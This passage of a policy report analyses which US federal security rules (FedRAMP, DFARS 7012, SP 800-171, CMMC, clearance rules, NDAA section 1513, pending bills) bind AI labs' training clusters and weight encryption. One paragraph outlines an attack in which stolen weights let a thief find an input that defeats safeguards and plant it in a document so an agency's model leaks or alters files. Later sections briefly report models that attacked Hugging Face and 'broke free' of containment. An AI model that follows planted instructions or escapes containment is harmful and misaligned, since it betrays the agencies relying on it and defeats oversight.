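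DISA's requirements also extend to subcontractors that provide cloud offerings, including maintenance contractors who can see customer information or affect the security of the service. This would cover a lab whose engineers help to run a model in another company's Level 5 cloud. The rule is hard to apply to a lab that delivers the weights and has no further access, even though a sabotaged weights file could affect security. Under either reading, the rule covers the offering and the people who maintain it, with no mention of the supplier's other computers.

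Stolen model weights could also put agency data at risk. A thief could study the model without the provider watching, find an input that defeats its safeguards, and hide that input in a document that an agency's model will read, making the model leak or alter files. This is a serious risk for models that work with tools. But an attacker can also practise on the public version of many models with an ordinary account, so it is hard to show that a theft would make a successful attack on an agency "likely" in FedRAMP's sense.

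An assessor who accepted that argument could bring the training cluster into scope, but SC-28(1) would still let the lab choose which stored information to encrypt. FedRAMP acknowledges in its note on federal customer data that an agency's contract may require a provider to protect additional data. For now, a contract is the surest way for an agency to require encryption of the lab's own copies.

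## Which other federal rules bind a lab's own systems?

Some federal contracts contain security rules for a company's own computers. Most of these rules apply only where government information is present, so they do not cover a training cluster that holds none. The main exception is section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, which applies to model weights and the data used to develop a model. It does not mention encryption, and it will not bind a lab until the Defense Department turns it into contract terms.

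### The defence contract clause

The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS) contains the Defense Department's own purchasing rules. Clause 252.204-7012, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), requires a contractor to provide "adequate security" on each covered contractor information system. A system is covered if it is unclassified, is owned by the contractor or operated for it, and processes, stores or transmits covered defense information.

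That information includes all categories of CUI, according to a rule in the Federal Register (2016). It must also be linked to the contract: either the department marked and supplied it, or the contractor collected, developed, used or stored it while performing the contract.

Suppose a lab wins an Army contract to build an assistant for helicopter mechanics, and the Army sends it 3,000 marked maintenance manuals. The clause covers the file server that stores the manuals and the laptops engineers read them on. If the lab fine-tunes a model on the manuals using its own cluster, the clause covers that cluster too, but not the separate one where the lab pre-trained the base model a year earlier.

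The word "developed" could extend the clause to some model weights. The clause protects controlled technical information, which is technical information with a military or space application and restrictions on its release. Its examples of technical information include data sets and software code. A model the lab builds for the Army under the contract could therefore count as covered defense information, even if the lab trained it only on its own data. Ordinary commercial weights very probably do not count, because the lab did not develop them for the contract and government rules usually do not restrict their release.

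If the lab keeps covered information on another company's cloud, that cloud must meet requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate. If the lab's system is part of a cloud service the lab operates on the government's behalf, the Defense Department's cloud rules apply instead.

The clause will not apply to some labs. According to *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, a page from the defence industry group ND-ISAC, the department omits it from contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf items. A contractor must include it in a subcontract only if the work involves covered defense information or support that the department has designated as operationally critical. A lab that supplies model weights to a cloud company and never handles military data could therefore not be bound by it.

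The clause also requires contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. They must preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and give the department access for forensic analysis if it asks. They must check whether the intruder reached other systems on the network, which could extend the investigation to a training cluster. But if thieves copied weights from a cluster with no covered information and touched nothing else, the clause would usually not require the lab to report the theft.

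### What SP 800-171 requires a contractor to encrypt

For systems that a contractor runs for its own purposes, the clause requires compliance with NIST Special Publication 800-171, a set of security requirements for CUI held outside the government. The clause's standard text calls for the version in effect when the department invites bids, but ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* explains that the department has overridden this and holds contractors to Revision 2.

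Revisions 2 and 3 differ on encryption:

| Subject | Revision 2 | Revision 3 |
|---|---|---|
| CUI in transit | Cryptography, unless physical safeguards protect it | Cryptography |
| CUI in storage | Protect its confidentiality, by encryption or other means | Cryptography |
| Type of cryptography | FIPS-validated, where it protects the confidentiality of CUI | Left for the organisation to define |
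| Keys | Establish and manage them | Establish and manage them according to defined requirements |

Revision 3 requires encryption in more situations than Revision 2 but is less strict about which encryption products qualify. Neither requires encrypted memory. In the helicopter example, Revision 2 would let the lab send the manuals between two machines in plain text if the cable were adequately protected physically, much as FedRAMP's older rules did. It would also let the lab protect the stored copies with locked rooms and access controls instead of encrypting them.

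For years, contractors largely vouched for their own compliance. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme adds checks, and Summit 7's *DFARS 7012*, a vendor's guide, describes it as the enforcement layer for the clause. Level 1 of CMMC covers basic protection of ordinary contract information, Level 2 covers the requirements of SP 800-171 Revision 2, and Level 3 adds requirements for resisting more capable attackers. Depending on the contract, a company at Level 2 assesses itself or hires an accredited assessor. The department planned to make outside assessments a common condition of new contracts from 10 November 2026.

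CMMC's scoping rules give a lab a strong reason to keep its training cluster separate from its defence work. A machine is out of scope if it cannot handle CUI, does not help to protect the systems that do, and is physically or logically separate from them. An assessor could treat the cluster as in scope if it shares a network with the file server that holds the manuals and only a company policy keeps them off the cluster. The lab would then have to document how it manages the risk. The lab can comply most simply by building a small, isolated environment for the Army's files, but this would not change how it protects its most valuable weights.

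### Anthropic's attestation for Claude Enterprise

Anthropic has a third-party attestation that Claude Enterprise meets SP 800-171 Revision 3, and it tells government customers that they may use the product for CUI on that basis. Customers can read the 2026 attestation letter only under a non-disclosure agreement.

The attestation concerns customers' CUI in Claude Enterprise. Anthropic does not present it as covering the clusters where it trains Claude, and an assessor applying SP 800-171 would have little reason to examine those clusters unless CUI could reach them. The attestation is therefore weak evidence about the security of Claude's weights.

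Anthropic's letter attesting to SP 800-171 Revision 3 is also less useful to defence contractors than its subject suggests. They need Revision 2 for their own systems, and Revision 3 leaves the type of cryptography open, so a reader of the letter should check whether Anthropic specified FIPS-validated modules. A contractor that puts covered defense information into someone else's cloud service must make sure that the service meets the equivalent of FedRAMP Moderate. This requirement appears to apply to Claude Enterprise, because the Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) describes it as managed software-as-a-service. An SP 800-171 attestation alone does not satisfy the requirement.

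For now, the supply-chain designation matters more than the attestation, because it keeps defence contractors from using Claude in any of their work for the department. The attestation is more useful to companies that handle CUI for civilian agencies, if their contracts allow it.

### When clearance rules apply to a lab's premises

The National Industrial Security Program's operating manual, a federal regulation at 32 CFR part 117, binds companies that need access to classified information. A lab comes under it only if a contract or another government requirement gives its staff a reason to see classified material. The value of the lab's model, or the risk that a foreign government might want to steal it, is not enough alone.

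The effect on the lab's buildings depends on where the staff do that work:

- If the lab's engineers work only inside a military data centre or another company's Secret cloud, the lab needs a facility clearance but may have no permission to keep classified material in its own offices.
- If the lab stores classified files or runs classified computers on its own premises, the government must also approve the storage area and the computers.
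- If the lab trains a model on classified data in its own building, the training system itself needs approval for classified work.

In the first two cases, the manual's rules for classified computers do not apply to an unclassified training cluster elsewhere. The May 2026 agreements to put AI on classified networks could therefore bring several labs under the clearance system without changing how they encrypt their clusters.

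A facility clearance puts some duties on the whole company. Its senior officials need clearances, and the government examines foreign ownership or influence, which could matter for a lab with large foreign investors. The company must also run an insider threat programme, but this focuses on people with clearances, and many of the researchers with access to a lab's weights may not have one.

Another of these duties could apply to a training cluster. A cleared company must report to the FBI any actual, probable or possible espionage or sabotage at any of its locations. If a cleared lab found a foreign agent copying weights from its commercial cluster, it would very likely have to report this, even if the cluster held nothing classified. The rule does not require the lab to have encrypted the weights.

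### Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act

Section 1513 of the FY2026 NDAA, enacted on 18 December 2025, directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI that the department acquires. The secretary must then amend the DFARS, "or take other similar action", to make contractors follow it. Ferraro, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, calls the provision "CMMC for AI" and an important first.

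#### Whom and what it covers

The section applies to any entity that develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered AI technology under a contract or other agreement with the department. It defines that technology as an AI system acquired by the department and "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle". The definition names these components:

- source code
- model weights
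- details of the methods and algorithms used to develop the system
- data used in its development
- software for evaluating whether it is trustworthy.

The definition does not name training clusters, but its list is not exhaustive, so the department could argue that a cluster is a component "involved in the development" of the system. It may not need that argument, because a rule that protects weights and development data from theft would in practice apply to the machines that hold them. The main difference from the 7012 clause and CMMC is that those two depend on the presence of government information.

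Two disputes about coverage are likely. First, the department often buys access to a hosted model without receiving a copy, so a lab could argue that the department has not "acquired" the system. Congress included hosting and deployment in the definition of a covered entity, so the better reading is that hosted models count, but the text does not settle the question. Second, a lab's model may reach the department through Amazon or another cloud company. If the lab has no agreement of its own with the department, the cloud company may be the only covered entity. It would have to protect its copy of the weights, but the lab's own copies might again fall outside the rule.

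#### What it requires

Section 1513 requires the framework to address theft, tampering, poisoned training data, insider threats and continuous monitoring. The department must draw on NIST's 800-series publications and extend existing schemes such as CMMC, as far as feasible. The section doesn't mention encryption, keys or FIPS validation, but the NIST publications and CMMC contain encryption requirements, so the framework probably will too.

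The department would have to change CMMC's scoping rules, though. If it only added AI requirements, a cluster without CUI would remain out of scope, and the framework would leave out much of what Congress listed.

The highest tier of requirements, for the most capable AI systems, must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". As the Level 6 rules showed, the government's standards for national security systems call for cryptography in transit and NSA-approved products. Applying those standards literally to a lab's cluster would go far beyond what FedRAMP High requires there. But "similar" allows for milder requirements, and the same section requires the secretary to tailor requirements narrowly, compare their costs with their benefits, and consider the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

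#### Deadlines and progress

Section 1513 sets only one deadline. The department had to give the congressional defence committees a status update within 180 days of enactment, by 16 June 2026. The section sets no deadline for writing the framework or changing the DFARS, though the department must include timelines and milestones in the framework.

As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have published the framework or a proposed contract clause. It may have sent its update to the committees without publishing it, since the law does not require that document to be public. A neighbouring provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, calls for a department-wide policy on AI security and a report on threats and protective measures by 31 August 2026. That section applies mainly to the government.

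Meanwhile, the department has kept signing agreements with AI companies, so any later framework will probably have to change contracts that are already running.

### The 2027 defence bill and other proposals

The fiscal 2027 NDAA could set firmer requirements, but Congress does not appear to have finished it. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its version, S. 4784, on 15 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The House passed its own on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate version, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared two separate texts. In November, a spending summary from Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Defense, 2027*,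 still cited the act by its Senate bill number.

The Senate Armed Services Committee lists security standards for AI agents among the main provisions of its version, along with grants to help small businesses pay for CMMC Level 2. The committee also wants a plan for private data centres on military bases, which could put some clusters behind military fences. Its summary doesn't mention a requirement to secure model weights, but it may omit some provisions.

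House members proposed two amendments that come closer to covering training systems. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026) would have the department issue guidance on insider threats at AI contractors, and it lists "training infrastructure" among the things that may need stronger protection. However, it expressly makes the guidance voluntary. Another amendment, on the House Rules Committee (2026) website, would require the department's AI office to prepare strategies for protecting advanced AI weights from well-resourced attackers, including nation-states, but would impose no duty on the labs.

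#### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

The proposal with the most detailed duties for labs is the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, a Senate bill from the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the department. The secretary would have 180 days to issue regulations requiring these companies to:

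- disclose their security practices and who has access to model weights and training
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery
- report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem is material
- certify at least every 90 days that the information they have given is still accurate.

The bill would fill a gap in the present reporting rules by requiring a covered lab to tell the department about weights stolen from its own cluster, even if the thieves took no government data. It would not require the lab to encrypt those weights, though having to describe its security every quarter may embarrass the lab into improving it. On Fox, Banks described such reporting language as part of his work on the NDAA, so some version could pass with the defence act.

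#### Narrower and broader bills

Other bills address parts of the problem:

- A bipartisan Senate bill would have the NSA write a security playbook covering training environments, as ExecutiveGov reports. The playbook would include procedures for protecting weights, according to PYMNTS, but it would be guidance.
- The House subcommittee that handles cyber policy proposed a central programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, set out in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Mondaq (2026) notes that it would include problems arising in development and testing, but found other details vague.
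- The FRONTIER Act is a broader AI bill. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containment after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Containment rules could apply directly to a lab's internal testing systems, but their purpose is to keep models in, while encryption helps to keep thieves out.

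Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

#### Measures the government has not published

The White House has also acted without Congress. President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI in June 2026. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the resulting framework a de facto licensing system and reports that the administration had still not released it in mid-October. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a separate memo in June told the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described work on safety measures that neither the White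 House nor the companies had made public.

Labs may therefore already have accepted security conditions that outsiders cannot read. An agency will have to ask to find out whether these conditions require encryption.

### What the labs have promised

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted voluntary commitments announced by the White House. They agreed to treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff whose jobs require it, run programmes to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. The commitments do not specify encryption or name a standard that an assessor could test against.

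Anthropic went further in May 2025, announcing that it had introduced more than 100 security controls under its own safety policy. Some require a second person to approve access to model weights. Others limit how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. Because the files are very large, a slow transfer gives staff time to notice a theft. Anthropic did not claim that these measures would stop the most capable state attackers.

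These measures apply to a lab's own systems, which FedRAMP mostly doesn't cover, so they may protect weights better than any current federal rule. But a lab writes its own policy and can change it. A customer that relies on one of these measures should put it in the contract, along with a right to inspect evidence of compliance.

### Should government rules cover training clusters?

Supporters of stronger rules first cite the risk of theft. Banks told Vincent that adversaries are working to steal American AI and will exploit any weak link. Gillibrand warned of potentially catastrophic consequences if the military deploys powerful AI without guardrails. Senator Mark Kelly, a sponsor of the NSA playbook bill, told PYMNTS about dependence on AI, "If it's vulnerable, we're vulnerable." The present rules leave a gap that supports their case, because thieves can look for a copy of a model outside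 the government's cloud.

The main objection is that security rules would slow the labs down. Congress took that concern seriously enough to write it into section 1513, and Jackson's amendment avoids it by imposing no duties. Tucker reports that the companies were proposing their own ideas to keep receiving federal contracts, which suggests they prefer negotiation to fixed rules.

How much a rule would slow a lab depends on what it requires. Encrypting weights on disk and whenever they leave the cluster should slow a lab little, and many labs probably do it already. Encrypting every link between thousands of accelerators could require new hardware or slow down training. Requiring FIPS-validated modules throughout could keep a cluster on old software while testing laboratories check the new versions. The objection is reasonable against extending the whole FedRAMP High baseline to training,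 but weak against a short rule about stored and transmitted weights.

A second objection is that companies might treat a rule for training clusters as the most they need to do. FedRAMP made this argument about government minimums when it stopped filling in the blanks in its controls. The risk would be greater if the rule concentrated on encryption. Limits on access and outgoing data would do more than encryption to stop an intruder with an administrator's account, so a good rule would include them.

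Rules based on defence purchasing also do not cover labs that do not sell to the department. Section 1513 and the Banks–Gillibrand bill might not apply to Anthropic, now that the department has ended its contracts with it. To cover frontier labs regardless of defence contracts, Congress would need to pass a separate law and decide which labs qualify as frontier labs and which agency would inspect them.
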